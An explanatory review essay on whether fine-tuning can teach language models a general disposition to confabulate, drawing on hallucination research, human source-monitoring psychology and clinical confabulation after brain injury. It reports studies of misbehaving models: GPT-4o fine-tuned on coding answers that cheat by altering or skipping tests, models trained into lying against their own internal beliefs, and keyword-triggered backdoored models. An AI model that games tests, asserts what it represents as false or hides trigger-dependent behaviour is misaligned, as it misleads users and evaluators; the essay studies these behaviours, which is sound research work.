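# Can fine-tuning teach a language model a general disposition to confabulate?

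## What it means to confabulate, and what fine-tuning could change

To confabulate is to present false content as if it were known or remembered, with no intent to deceive. The term comes from medicine. Patients with certain kinds of brain damage describe events that never took place, and stay confident when someone contradicts them. One cause is Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots, also produce fluent falsehoods, which AI researchers usually call hallucinations. Developers can make these more or less frequent by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a smaller set of examples. Researchers disagree about what such training changes, and in particular about whether it can give a model a general tendency to make things up.

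In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, a 2025 paper from OpenAI, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 synthetic answers to coding tasks. Each answer was a cheat that altered or skipped the automatic tests a program should pass, or wrote the expected outputs straight into the code. When asked about events after its knowledge cutoff, the date at which its training data ends, the model invented substantially more answers than a copy trained on legitimate coding answers, although the training had nothing to do with current events. The comparison with that copy matters because the researchers also saw hallucination rise with any fine-tuning, benign or malicious. A version of the smaller model o3-mini that had learned to cheat by trial and error showed no such rise on this test.

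Several changes could explain the GPT-4o result. Forgetting is unlikely to be the direct cause, since the model had never learned about these events. The training may have taught it to give an answer whatever the question, weakened some check that normally leads to "I don't know", or made it less honest in general. The false answers would look much the same in each case.

### Familiar and unfamiliar questions

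A language model acquires most of its factual knowledge in pretraining, when it learns to predict each token (a word or piece of a word) in a vast body of text from the tokens before it. Supervised fine-tuning uses the same objective on far fewer examples, each pairing a prompt x with a target response y. It adjusts the model's parameters to reduce −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₍<ₜ₎), that is, to make each token of the target more probable given the prompt and the tokens so far. The formula has no term for what the model knew beforehand. If the target names a town's county, training makes that name more probable whether or not the model learned it in pretraining. In reinforcement learning, the other common method, the model produces its own answers and a score determines which of them become more likely. Fine-tuning is narrow when the examples come from one subject or task.

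A question is unfamiliar to a model if the model did not learn the answer in pretraining. Researchers can't look this up in the model's parameters, so they estimate familiarity by asking the question repeatedly. In *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) put each question to Google's PaLM 2 under ten different sets of worked examples, and took the model's top answer and 16 random samples each time. They counted a fact as unknown if none of these answers was right, which was the case for about 36% of the questions in their dataset. For example, the model always named Ernest Holmes correctly as the founder of Science of Mind, but when asked where Benedict is located, it answered Louisiana, New Mexico, Washington and Texas, and never the correct Hubbard County. For trivia questions, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) used a graded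 score instead, the number of wrong answers among 12 samples, in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*.

Such methods can miss knowledge that a different wording would have brought out. It is safer to test the model on things it cannot know, such as events after its training or invented entities. *PhantomBench* (2026) reports that a model's behaviour on non-existent concepts is a reliable proxy for its behaviour on rare real ones.

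### Confabulation and its neighbours

Suppose a person answers the question about Benedict with "Louisiana". She confabulates if she knows nothing about the place but the answer comes to her as something she knows. She lies if she knows it is in Hubbard County and says Louisiana anyway. If she says "Louisiana, but I'm guessing", she may have no better basis for her answer than when she confabulates, but she doesn't falsely claim to know it. She makes an honest error if she repeats what she read in an old atlas that misplaced the town. She has a perceptual hallucination if she hears a voice say "Louisiana" in a silent room.

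Intent is hard to attribute to a language model, but we can compare the model's answer with what it otherwise treats as true. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on false answers to ordinary questions. Afterwards the models gave wrong answers in free text, while their probabilities on multiple-choice versions still favoured the right ones. This is lying in the sense that matters here, which requires no assumption about motives. *LLMs Deceive Unintentionally* (2025) similarly treats dishonesty as an inconsistency between a model's belief and its output. In *Redefining "Hallucination" in LLMs*, by contrast, Berberette, Hutchins and Sadovnik (2024) asked the small model LLaMA-2 7B for a source for its description of detritivores, and it cited and summarised an article that does not exist. Confabulation is the better word for this case, since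 there is no evidence that the model represented the citation as false.

There are different kinds of honest error. Berberette and colleagues also asked ChatGPT for two times the derivative of 3x². It answered 12 instead of 12x, apparently because it interpreted "two times" as a request for the second derivative. People make a similar mistake when asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the ark. Many say "two", though they know it was Noah. In *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) call the counterpart in models a semantic illusion, meaning a confident wrong answer that some rewording of the question corrects. They reserve "confabulation" for confident errors that no rewording corrects, on the hypothesis that the knowledge is absent or out of reach. This narrow definition assumes that knowledge is missing, but psychologists dispute how much confabulation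 comes from damaged memory and how much from a failure to check what is recalled, so the broader clinical definition is a safer starting point.

Kim and colleagues make a stronger case about guesses. They exclude any answer that openly expresses uncertainty, because readers can see that it may be wrong. Yet only 35% of the conference papers they audited defined hallucination as a confident or plausible error. Of the 24 first authors who answered their survey, 23 thought that researchers should separate hallucination from uncertainty, but only four had done so in their own work. Published hallucination rates therefore often count honest guesses along with confabulations.

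The wording of an answer rarely shows which of these it is. For *A Geometric Taxonomy of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026), people answered questions whose answers they did not know. One person, writing about American retirement accounts, invented a flat 15% withdrawal tax and compulsory payouts at 65, using correct financial vocabulary throughout. The exercise borrows from what clinicians call provoked confabulation. But someone who makes up an answer on request may know they are doing so, in which case only the text resembles a patient's.

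### The dispute over the word

Some AI researchers would like to replace "hallucination" with "confabulation". Sui, Duede and colleagues (2024), in *Confabulation*, give three reasons. First, "hallucination" implies sensory experience, which people should not accidentally attribute to a language model. Second, "confabulation" is more neutral because it is less stigmatizing to people with mental illness and makes it clearer that no malice is involved. Third, it also applies to healthy people, who fill in the details of half-remembered stories. *Auditing the Synthetic Memoir* (2026), a study that checks AI-written autobiography against documented records of the person's life, adopts the term because the false entries it examines are coherent first-person narrative rather than random noise.

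However, "hallucination" and "confabulation" both come from psychiatry and draw an analogy with human minds, as Sui and colleagues concede. In a survey that Kim and colleagues cite, about 40% of researchers preferred "fabrication".

The objection is strong where the word implies that a model has a mental life. *Large Language Models are Null-Shot Learners* (2024) comes close to implying this. Its prompts refer models to a section of examples that does not exist, and it suggests that the models may "honestly believe" in the section. The objection is weaker when researchers use the comparison with human confabulation to generate hypotheses. Psychologists distinguish faults of memory from faults of checking, which include faults in source monitoring, or judging where the content of a memory came from. Experimenters can look for each of these faults in a model without deciding whether it believes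 anything. "Hallucination" remains useful as the usual word for fluent output that is false or unsupported, whatever the cause.

### A disposition or a habit

A general disposition to confabulate would be a stable tendency that holds across subjects and tasks. A model with this disposition might answer familiar questions well but fabricate whenever a question went beyond its knowledge, whatever the subject, the format of the answer or the wording of the request. A habit tied to the training format would be narrower. For example, a model trained on short trivia answers may answer every short trivia question, even when it doesn't know the answer, but still abstain when asked to write a biography of someone it has no information about.

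Gekhman and colleagues found that training on unknown facts of one kind, such as where places are, encouraged errors on other kinds of question, such as who founded an organisation, though the question format stayed the same. The cheating GPT-4o model's behaviour spread across both subject and format, from writing code to answering questions about the news. This is more suggestive of a general disposition, but it rests on a single test of invented facts. Improvements can spread too. *The Curious Case of Factuality Finetuning* (2025) reports that models trained to be more factual in one domain, such as biographies, became more factual in others, such as plot summaries. In contrast, Villegas-Suarez and colleagues describe work by Dubiński and colleagues on models that misbehaved only when certain keywords or contexts were present. An evaluator using general prompts would find nothing wrong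 with such a model.

A model can give more false answers without becoming more disposed to confabulate. If it loses half its knowledge, for example, it will meet more questions whose answers it doesn't know, and will make more false statements even if its tendency to answer without knowledge stays the same.

### Sensitivity and answer threshold

Signal-detection theory, which psychologists use to study how people tell a faint signal from noise, makes the distinction precise. Suppose each question produces a monitoring signal in the model, an internal measure of how well it knows a candidate answer. The model answers if the signal exceeds a threshold t and abstains otherwise. Assume the signal is normally distributed with standard deviation 1, and that its mean is 0 for unknown items and d′, the sensitivity, for known ones. The model then answers a share 1 − Φ(t) of unknown items and 1 − Φ(t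 − d′) of known ones, where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution.

The table starts from a separation of 1.5 and a threshold halfway between the means, then changes either the separation or the threshold. Its last column assumes equal numbers of known and unknown questions, and that the model's answers to known questions are all right and its answers to unknown questions are all wrong.

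| | Separation | Threshold | Known items answered | Unknown items answered | False share of all answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1.5 | 0.75 | 77% | 23% | 23% |
| Lower threshold | 1.5 | −0.5 | 98% | 69% | 41% |
| Lower sensitivity | 0.5 | 0.25 | 60% | 40% | 40% |

Both changes raise fabrication, and an evaluator who saw only the last column could hardly tell them apart. The difference appears in the known items, where a model with a lower threshold answers nearly all of them, while a model with lower sensitivity begins to withhold answers it knows.

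The last row depends on a choice to keep the threshold midway between the two means. If the threshold had stayed at 0.75 while the signal for known items weakened, the model would answer only 40% of known items, and fabrication would remain at 23%. If unknown items had instead come to look familiar, with their mean rising to 1.0, the model would answer 60% of them at the same threshold and still answer 77% of known items. So a loss of sensitivity alone does not determine how much the model fabricates. In all of these cases, though, the model answers no more of the known items than before, whereas it answers more of them when the threshold drops.

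Researchers can estimate both quantities from behaviour. If H is the share of known items answered, F the share of unknown items answered, and z the inverse of Φ, then d′ = z(H) − z(F), and the threshold's position relative to the midpoint is c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) applies these formulas to a model's decisions about when to act. *AgentAbstain* (2026) does the same for AI agents that should sometimes decline a task, and finds that the two quantities can change independently. Between two generations of DeepSeek's models, sensitivity barely changed (1.27 to 1.32) while the bias towards acting grew from 0.49 to 0.76.

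Fine-tuning can produce something close to a pure threshold shift. *DeclineCraft* (2026) tested Trust-Align 3B, a small model trained to abstain when the documents supplied with a question do not contain the answer. Correct abstentions rose from 35.7% to 89.3%, but the model attempted only 43.6% of the answerable questions. On those, it was about as accurate as the model it came from. This shift was towards caution, and a shift in the other direction would look like the second row of the table.

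*Machine Psychometrics* (2026) also describes hallucination as a failure of sensitivity or an overly liberal criterion, but it counts lack of knowledge as a failure of sensitivity. It is better to separate the two, because a model can lack a fact and reliably detect that it does, in which case it abstains. Suppose the model in the first row starts with 100 facts it knows and 100 it doesn't. If fine-tuning erased 20 of the known facts, correct answers would fall from 77 to 62 and fabrications would rise from 23 to 27, with sensitivity and threshold both unchanged.

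There are four main accounts of what fine-tuning changes. Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) defend the damaged-knowledge account in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They argue that learning new facts distorts old ones, so the model errs on questions it used to answer correctly. In the learned-default account of Kang and colleagues, the model learns a type of response from its unfamiliar training examples and gives that type of response whenever it lacks knowledge. In the monitoring account, the fault lies in the internal signal or in control, the step that turns the signal into an answer or an abstention. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gives this account some support. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues provide evidence for the learned-dishonesty account, in which training a model to assert what it still represents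 as false makes it less honest in general. Its inventions would then be closer to lies than to confabulations.

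## How people judge where a memory came from

Psychologists have long studied how people can remember something correctly but make false reports because they are wrong about how they came to know it. *Source Monitoring*, an encyclopedia entry, gives the examples of someone believing they have taken their medicine when they only thought about taking it, and someone telling a joke to the friend they heard it from.

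### Memories without labels

In 1981 Marcia Johnson and Carol Raye proposed a theory of reality monitoring, which is how people judge whether they perceived something or only imagined it. In *Source Monitoring* (1993), Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out a wider framework that also covers how people tell two outside sources apart, such as a conversation and a newspaper. They used it to discuss eyewitness testimony, cryptomnesia (mistaking someone else's idea for one's own) and the way people absorb fiction into their general knowledge.

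The central claim is that people have to infer where a memory came from using its features, because memories carry no label of their source. *Monitoring what is real* (2017) lists the main features: details of time and place, sensory details such as colour or pitch, meaning and emotion, and traces of the mental work of forming the memory. Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures will probably conclude that they heard it on the radio. On average, memories of perceived events contain more sensory and contextual detail, while memories of imagined events contain more traces of mental work. Because these are only averages, an unusually vivid daydream may have as much sensory detail as the memory of a real but dull afternoon, and someone who relies on that detail will then misjudge the source.

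*And That's the Way It Was* (Nuest, 1993) summarises two early experiments by Johnson and coworkers that fit this picture. In one, people saw pictures two, five or eight times and also imagined each of them two, five or eight times. When they later estimated how often they had seen each picture, those with good visual imagery were worse at separating what they had seen from what they had imagined. In the other, people imagined words in their own voice or in another person's, then had to identify which words a speaker had spoken. They did better if they had imagined their own voice, presumably because it was harder to confuse with the speaker's. The first result is more informative because it is hard to attribute to weak memory. The good imagers seem to have made more errors because their mental images were too rich.

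In Johnson's framework, most source judgements are heuristic, meaning that people make them quickly and hardly notice doing so. For example, a person may take a memory for something they saw because it has plenty of visual detail. Such judgements fail when the feature they rely on has some other cause, as when someone assumes a name is famous because it seems familiar, but it seems familiar only because they read it an hour ago. These judgements also depend on how much detail a person requires, which varies with what is at stake.

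Systematic judgements are slower. The person looks for further memories and checks the candidate memory against what they know. For example, someone who seems to remember a conversation may realise that they have never met the other speaker and conclude that they imagined it. Checking takes time and attention, and people may skip it if the quick judgement has satisfied them. It can also go wrong, because general knowledge is an imperfect guide to particular events. *Source memory for advertisements* gives the example of people attributing a statement to a left-wing newspaper because its message fits the newspaper's politics, which they can do without remembering having read it. This inference is usually right, but it is wrong when the statement appeared somewhere unexpected.

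### Misleading text and the question asked

Eyewitness research tested these ideas. In a 1978 experiment that Nuest recounts, Loftus, Burns and Miller showed people slides of a red car at either a stop sign or a yield sign. Some of them then answered a question that mentioned the wrong sign. These people were more likely to choose the wrong slide when later asked to pick out the one they had seen. Psychologists call this the misinformation effect. Loftus proposed that new information overwrites the old memory, much as saving a changed essay under the same file name replaces the original.

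Lindsay and Johnson (1989) considered another explanation, that people remember both the event and the text but confuse which details came from which. Everyone in their experiment saw a picture. Half then read an accurate description of it, and the other half read a description that mentioned objects the picture did not contain. In the memory test, half of each group answered yes or no to whether each object had been in the picture. The rest said whether it had been in the picture, in the text, in both or in neither. The misinformation effect appeared only in the yes/no test.

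People answering the yes/no question could have remembered that an object came from the text and still said it was "present in the picture" because they trusted the description, so their errors might have reflected misplaced trust rather than faulty memory. The instructions for the source test might also have warned people that some objects appeared only in the text. Lindsay and Johnson therefore ran a second experiment, in which they asked the yes/no group whether they remembered seeing each object and removed the possible warning from the source test. The source question again eliminated the effect.

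Both experiments tested memory soon after people saw the picture, but witnesses often testify months or years later. Nuest repeated the second experiment with a one-week delay, expecting that people would by then be suggestible even when asked source questions, but they were not. Nuest also found that people with vivid imagery remembered the picture better but were more vulnerable to misleading suggestion, so better memory for the event again did not bring better judgement about the source.

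These results show that people can say "yes" to a false item even when they remember enough to reject it. A yes/no question makes it easy to accept anything familiar, whereas a source question directs attention to the features that distinguish a seen object from one mentioned in a text. The same memory can therefore produce different error rates under different questions, and an error under one question is only weak evidence that the person lacks the relevant information. The results don't refute overwriting, however, since an object that the text adds to a scene need not replace anything in memory.

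### Becoming famous overnight

Larry Jacoby and coworkers found a way to set familiarity against recollection. *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized* (Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley, 1989) reports experiments in which students read aloud a list of names such as Sebastian Weisdorf. They later saw these names again, mixed with new ones, and judged which belonged to famous people. In the two experiments most relevant here, the experimenters told the students before the fame test that every name on the first list was nonfamous. Students who remembered reading a name on that list could therefore reject it with certainty, but those who found it familiar without remembering why might judge it famous.

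In one of these experiments, 20 students read 40 names with full attention, and another 20 read them while listening to a stream of digits for runs of three odd numbers. In the other, which had 16 students in each group, everyone read the list with full attention, but half did the listening task during the fame test. A related experiment from the same year, for which Bjork and Bjork (2003) give the figures, varied the delay before the test instead. The table shows how often people in each group wrongly judged nonfamous names famous.

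| | New names | Names from the first list |
|---|---|---|
| **Attention while reading the list** | | |
| Full | 31% | 19% |
| Divided | 17% | 27% |
| **Attention during the fame test** | | |
| Full | 18% | 13% |
| Divided | 14% | 28% |
| **Delay before the fame test** | | |
| None | 21% | 12% |
| 24 hours | 8% | 16% |

In all three comparisons, people who can recollect the list make fewer errors on its names than on new names, while people who can't or don't recollect it make more.

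Dividing attention during reading weakened memory for the list. On a later recognition test, students who had read with full attention recognised 63% of the names and never mistook a new name for an old one. Those who had listened to digits while reading recognised 30% and mistook new names for old ones 11% of the time. To measure familiarity, Jacoby and colleagues estimated how often students judged a name famous when they did not recognise it from the list. With full attention, the estimate was 31% for new names and 51% for names they had read. With divided attention, it was 19% and 39%. The difference was 20 percentage points in both groups, so the listening task appears to have removed the students' means of discounting familiarity without reducing the familiarity itself.

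The students with poor recollection also became more cautious. They called fewer names famous in every category except names from the list, including fewer of the truly famous ones (49% against 62%), but they were no worse at telling famous names from new nonfamous ones. In signal detection terms, they raised their threshold and kept the same sensitivity. Jacoby and colleagues suggest they were trying to protect themselves against misleading familiarity. This didn't work well enough, because a stricter threshold makes people less willing to call any name famous, not just names that are familiar for the wrong reason.

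When the listening task came during the fame test, everyone had read the names under the same conditions, so there is no reason to think that one group had stored less than the other. The groups differed in how much attention they had for checking. Yet the errors were almost the same as when the students had hardly attended to the list while reading it (28% against 14% in one case, 27% against 17% in the other). It is therefore impossible to tell from the fame judgements alone whether a memory was weak or simply went unchecked. Separating the two would require removing the distraction and asking directly which names had been on the list. Jacoby and colleagues did not give a recognition test in the experiment that divided attention during the fame test, so they inferred the missing check from the design rather than measuring it.

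They also excluded 11 students who missed more than a quarter of the digit targets during the fame test. These 11 were over a third of those who had tried to do both tasks, and they judged fame much as people with full attention did. Some people seem to keep checking where a name came from even when told to concentrate on something else, and Jacoby reported being unable to stop doing so.

### Retrieval, monitoring and control

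Source judgements are one use of a more general ability to tell whether what comes to mind is correct. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, studied how people use that ability when they are free to say "I don't know". In their model, retrieval produces a best candidate answer, monitoring estimates the probability that it is correct, and control compares that probability with a threshold to decide whether to volunteer the answer or withhold it. The threshold depends on the rewards for right answers and the penalties for wrong ones. If a right answer gains G, a wrong one loses L, and withholding an answer gains and loses nothing, then answering has a positive expected value when the probability of being right exceeds L/(G + L).

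Koriat and Goldsmith distinguish the quantity of a memory report from its accuracy. Suppose a witness names three of the five people at an event. Quantity is 60%, but accuracy is 100% because all three were there. If the witness adds a fourth person who wasn't there, quantity stays at 60% and accuracy falls to 75%. The two measures can differ only under free report, where people may abstain, and are equal under forced report, where everyone must answer every question. A language model that has to answer every item on a benchmark is under forced report, so we can learn little from its score alone about what it would have withheld.

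An example adapted from one of their simulations shows how the steps interact. A person has a candidate answer to each of 110 questions, and 55 of the answers are right. The person holds ten answers with 0% confidence, ten with 10%, and so on up to ten with 100%. If the monitoring is well calibrated, none of the ten answers at 0% are right, one of the ten at 10% is right, and so on up to all ten at 100%. If the monitoring is uninformative, five of the ten answers at every level are right.

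| Monitoring | Threshold | Answers given | Right | Wrong | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either kind | None (forced report) | 110 | 55 | 55 | 50% |
| Well calibrated | 50% | 60 | 45 | 15 | 75% |
| Well calibrated | 80% | 30 | 27 | 3 | 90% |
| Uninformative | 50% | 60 | 30 | 30 | 50% |
| Uninformative | 80% | 30 | 15 | 15 | 50% |

Memory is the same in every row. With good monitoring, the option to abstain removes most of the wrong answers, but it also removes some right ones, and more of them as the threshold rises. Going from forced report to a threshold of 50% removes 40 wrong answers and 10 right ones. Raising the threshold to 80% removes only 12 more wrong answers and another 18 right ones. With uninformative monitoring, a cautious person gives fewer answers, but those answers are no more reliable. If monitoring were perfect, with 100% confidence in every right answer and 0%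 in every wrong one, the person could give all 55 right answers and no wrong ones.

People turned out to be fairly good at withholding their wrong answers. Koriat and Goldsmith gave 71 students in Haifa 60 general-knowledge questions, either with blanks to fill in or with five options each. The students first answered every question and rated their confidence. They then took the test again for money, with the option to skip questions. Among those who had to supply their own answers, 46.7% of answers were right when they had to answer every question. When they could skip, the accuracy of the answers they gave rose to 76.4% if a wrong answer cost as much as a right one earned, and to 88.1% if it cost ten times as much. Accuracy rose because they left answers out, not because they remembered more, as only about 1% of all the students' answers changed between the two tests.

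A simple threshold on the students' earlier confidence ratings accounted for 92% of their choices to answer or abstain. The average estimated threshold rose from 0.61 to 0.84 with the heavier penalty. By the formula above, the ideal values were 0.50 and 0.91, so the students adjusted in the right direction but not far enough. Their confidence was also a better predictor of whether they would volunteer an answer than of whether the answer was right, so they relied on it more than its accuracy justified, presumably because they had nothing better to go on.

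The second experiment varied the quality of monitoring by using different kinds of question. Thirty new students each answered 90 questions: 30 standard, 30 deceptive and 30 so difficult that they rarely brought any answer to mind. Deceptive questions tend to elicit a confident wrong answer, as when people name Sydney as the capital of Australia. Under forced report, the students got 11.8% of the deceptive questions right. Koriat and Goldsmith combined some standard and difficult questions into a set with almost the same forced-report performance, 11.2%. When the students could abstain, their accuracy rose to 63% on this matched set but only to 21% on the deceptive questions, below the 50% they needed to break even.

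Control does not explain this gap. The students' estimated thresholds were similar for standard and deceptive questions (0.68 and 0.63), and their confidence strongly influenced what they volunteered in both cases. On deceptive questions, however, their confidence barely predicted whether an answer was right. Koriat and Goldsmith conclude that monitoring affects the accuracy of a report independently of how much people remember. Signal-detection studies of recognition memory usually cannot show this, because when a test asks whether an item is old or new, the sensitivity measure d′ could reflect either the strength of the memory or the quality of the monitoring.

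### How separate is the monitor?

People's sense of what they know may come from what comes to mind and how easily, so it isn't evidence of an internal monitor with its own access to the truth. Koriat (1993) argued that the feeling of knowing, the sense that one knows an answer one can't at the moment recall, depends on whatever the attempt at retrieval brings to mind, including wrong information. For example, "Sydney" seems correct because it comes readily when someone asks for the Australian capital. In an experiment by Kelley and Lindsay, which Koriat and Goldsmith cite, showing people possible answers in advance made those answers come to mind more easily and raised confidence in them, whether they were right or wrong.

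On this view, monitoring relies on evidence from the same memory it is used to judge. Its quality can still vary independently of how much someone remembers, because it depends on whether ease, detail and familiarity are associated with correct answers to the questions being asked. A "monitoring failure" on one set of questions is therefore ambiguous, and does not by itself show that the monitoring process is damaged. The students who monitored poorly on deceptive questions had nothing wrong with them, and they monitored well on the standard questions in the same session.

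A poor memory need not lead to source errors or other false reports, provided that people can tell when they have forgotten. Koriat and Goldsmith describe a hypothetical witness who has forgotten almost everything but knows exactly which details to trust, so she says little and all of it is true. The students behaved somewhat like this witness on the matched questions, since they knew few of the answers and mostly left the rest unanswered.

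People judge a memory's source by features of the memory itself, and those features can be missing. *Information accumulation on the item versus source test of source monitoring* (Tanyas, Liss and Kuhlmann, 2024) restates a standard point of the theory, that recognising an item takes less complete information than identifying where it came from. A memory can therefore be strong enough to seem familiar but too sparse to show why. Jacoby's students probably had memories like this for many of the names they read while listening to digits. Their ability to check a memory's source may have been intact, but they remembered too little about where they had seen the names, so they mistook some of them for famous ones.

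In such a case, memory faults and monitoring faults are hard to tell apart even in principle, and psychologists are still working out how far retrieving an item overlaps with retrieving its source. Poor memory alone seems enough to cause some source errors. But how many it causes also depends on the question, on how much attention people can spare, and on whether they treat unexplained familiarity as a reason to answer or to hold back.

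## What confabulating patients have lost

In the experiments on healthy people, false memories concerned things like names and road signs. After certain brain injuries, people can also be wrong about where they are and what they have to do that day. *The mechanisms of spontaneous and provoked confabulations* (Schnider, von Daniken and Gutbrod, 1996) describes a 58-year-old woman in a hospital in Bern who walked into another patient's room and called it her living room. One morning she packed her suitcase and said goodbye to a nurse, explaining that she had to feed her little boy. All her children were adults, and she got upset whenever the staff told her so. She had a severe memory disorder, but forgetting alone does not explain why she packed to go and feed a small child.

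### Who confabulates

The Russian psychiatrist Sergei Korsakoff described confabulation in malnourished heavy drinkers in the 19th century. It is still typical of Korsakoff syndrome, in which a lack of vitamin B1 damages the thalamus and the mammillary bodies, deep brain structures that memory depends on. According to *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013), reports of patients who act on their confabulations now mostly involve head injury, encephalitis or a ruptured aneurysm (a weak, bulging stretch of artery) in the anterior communicating artery. That artery runs beneath the frontal lobes, so a rupture there often damages the orbitofrontal cortex, just above the eyes, and the overlapping ventromedial prefrontal cortex.

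Caetano, Pinho and colleagues (2023), in *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation*, cite a review by Gilboa and Moscovitch in which 81% of confabulators had prefrontal damage, most often in these two areas. But some confabulators have no visible frontal damage, and many people with frontal damage don't confabulate. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, count more than 20 brain regions where damage has accompanied confabulation.

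A patient diagnosed with Korsakoff's syndrome can also have another condition that contributes to the confabulation. *Observations on the Clinical Features of the Wernicke–Korsakoff Syndrome* (2023) describes a heavy drinker, AB, who had the typical signs of the syndrome but confabulated for weeks about recent events, her own life and general knowledge. Her doctors then found a large cervical cancer and concluded that its indirect effects on her brain had contributed to her symptoms.

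*Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex* (McCormick, Ciaramelli and colleagues, 2018) compares people who have ventromedial damage with people who have damage to the hippocampus, which the brain needs to form lasting memories of events. Hippocampal patients may know their home address and the name of their old school, but they can't picture any moment of a past event in detail. In one study, patients with ventromedial damage described single moments as fully as healthy people did. In another, they could say little about how an event lasting minutes or hours had unfolded. This suggests that patients with ventromedial damage have stored a good deal but have trouble finding and assembling it. However, injuries to either region often cut the connections between the two, so it is hard to say which region does what.

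### From two types to four

Clinicians have long suspected that the word "confabulation" covers more than one disorder. In 1901 Karl Bonhoeffer distinguished dreamlike inventions from those that seemed to hide an embarrassing gap in memory. In 1987 Michael Kopelman instead distinguished provoked confabulations, which a question or a memory test elicits, from spontaneous ones, which patients produce unprompted. He had asked patients with Korsakoff's syndrome or Alzheimer's disease to recall short stories. Their false additions resembled those of healthy people who recalled the stories after a longer delay, so he took provoked confabulation to be a normal response to a weak memory. He attributed the spontaneous type to incoherent retrieval, probably caused by frontal lobe damage in addition to amnesia.

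It is hard to be sure that nothing prompted a patient's remark, and some later researchers used "spontaneous" to mean severe. Schnider and colleagues used a stricter test, asking whether the patient had ever acted on a confabulation. A man who says he is due to address parliament counts as a spontaneous confabulator only if he acts on it, for example by packing a bag. To measure provoked confabulation, they counted the false words patients produced when recalling a list.

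Under these definitions, patients could have either type of confabulation without the other. The woman with the suitcase produced no false words and was usually astonished to hear that she had learned a list. Another woman, aged 42, had a head injury from a car accident. She knew where she was, managed her daily activities and never confabulated in conversation, but she produced 37 false words, compared with an average of one in healthy people. Most of these false words came from other memory tests, some of which she had taken days before.

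Patients who produced the most false words also tended to recall more of the true ones (the correlation with delayed recall was 0.76). Schnider and colleagues inferred that provoked confabulation is a side effect of searching a poor memory more widely. Such patients would then be much like people with a low threshold for answering, who report more of everything. But the correlation came from only 16 patients, and it was just 0.09 in a later study from the same group.

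In that later study, *Forms of confabulation* (2012), Nahum, Bouzerda-Wahlen and colleagues tested Schnider's newer scheme of four forms of confabulation on 29 patients with amnesia. They measured the forms separately and looked for cognitive tests that predicted each one.

| Form | What the patient does | What predicted it |
|---|---|---|
| Intrusions | Produces false words when recalling a list | None of the tests |
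| Momentary confabulation | Makes false statements, usually in reply to questions | Slowness in switching between tasks; answering questions about invented things |
| Behaviourally spontaneous confabulation | Acts on false beliefs and is disoriented | Failure to disregard memories that do not apply now |
| Fantastic confabulation | Tells nonsensical or impossible stories | One patient only, with severe and widespread impairment |

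The patient in the last row said that soldiers had landed a helicopter in his garden to kill him because he was a spy. He gave more false answers to questions than anyone else in the study but produced only one false word in the list test.

The categories in the table overlap. The scheme treats the condition of patients who acted on their confabulations as a special case of momentary confabulation, and these patients also made about twice as many momentary confabulations as the others (10 against 5 on average). Much of that difference came from questions about the date and place, and it was no longer statistically significant without those questions.

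### Learning without knowing what applies now

All 16 patients in the 1996 study had severe amnesia, and none could recall more than four words from the word list after a delay. Yet only six acted on false memories, and these six did no worse than the other ten on any word-list measure of learning or recall. Amnesia this severe is therefore not enough to produce behaviourally spontaneous confabulation.

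To find out what else the confabulators lacked, Schnider and colleagues designed a test with two runs. In the first, patients saw a series of 120 pictures, one at a time, and said whether each had already appeared. Eight pictures appeared six times each, which gave 40 repetitions to detect, and the rest appeared once. Repeats were on average 20 pictures apart, too many to hold in short-term memory. Confabulators did about as well as other amnesic patients, and some of them scored in the normal range.

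An hour later the patients did the task again with the same pictures, but different ones repeated. The researchers told them to forget the first run and report only repetitions within the second. Every picture was now familiar, so the patients could no longer use familiarity to tell whether a picture had already appeared in the current run. The researchers divided false alarms by hits in each run and subtracted the first ratio from the second. A patient who had 32 hits in each run, with 4 false alarms in the first and 20 in the second, would score 20/32 − 4/32 = 0.5.

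All five confabulators who took this test scored higher than every other patient and every healthy volunteer. The amnesic patients who did not act on false memories scored no differently from the healthy volunteers. The confabulators must have stored the pictures, or they would not have mistaken them for repetitions. They could not tell whether the memory came from this run or the previous one. The number of false words in list recall did not correlate with scores on this test.

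Dividing by hits only roughly corrects for a general readiness to say yes. When people lower their threshold for saying yes, false alarms usually grow proportionally faster than hits, so a patient who lowered theirs between the two runs would also get a higher score. There is no obvious reason why only confabulators would do this, but the score alone can't rule it out.

Nahum and colleagues added a task that does not depend on recognising pictures. Patients repeatedly predicted which of two faces would have a black disc on its nose. After several correct predictions the disc failed to appear, which meant that it had moved to the other face. Confabulators stayed with the old face on 74% of these occasions, compared with 24% for other amnesic patients. They also scored higher on the picture test (0.52 against 0.18). A rule combining face-task errors with delayed recall correctly classified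 93% of patients, but Nahum and colleagues had fitted the rule to those same patients. The groups were also less closely matched for amnesia than before, since the confabulators recalled fewer words after a delay.

Schnider argues from results like these that the orbitofrontal cortex acts as a reality filter. When a memory comes to mind that does not apply to the present, this area signals as much within about 200 to 300 milliseconds, before the person recognises the memory. Schnider proposes that the same signal lets animals stop responding when an expected reward does not arrive, which psychologists call extinction. Without it, patients mistake old habits for current duties and do not learn from repeatedly being wrong. A retired psychiatrist whom Schnider treated kept leaving therapy sessions to see patients of her own, though she never found any.

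Other evidence supports this account of patients who act on false beliefs. The orbitofrontal area most often damaged in these patients becomes active when healthy people do the second run correctly, and individual patients stopped confabulating as their scores on the test returned to normal. The proposed filter is a different kind of monitoring from the one Koriat and Goldsmith studied. The students they tested judged how likely an answer was to be right, while Schnider's patients fail to sense whether a memory, even an accurate one, is relevant now.

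### Questions nobody could answer

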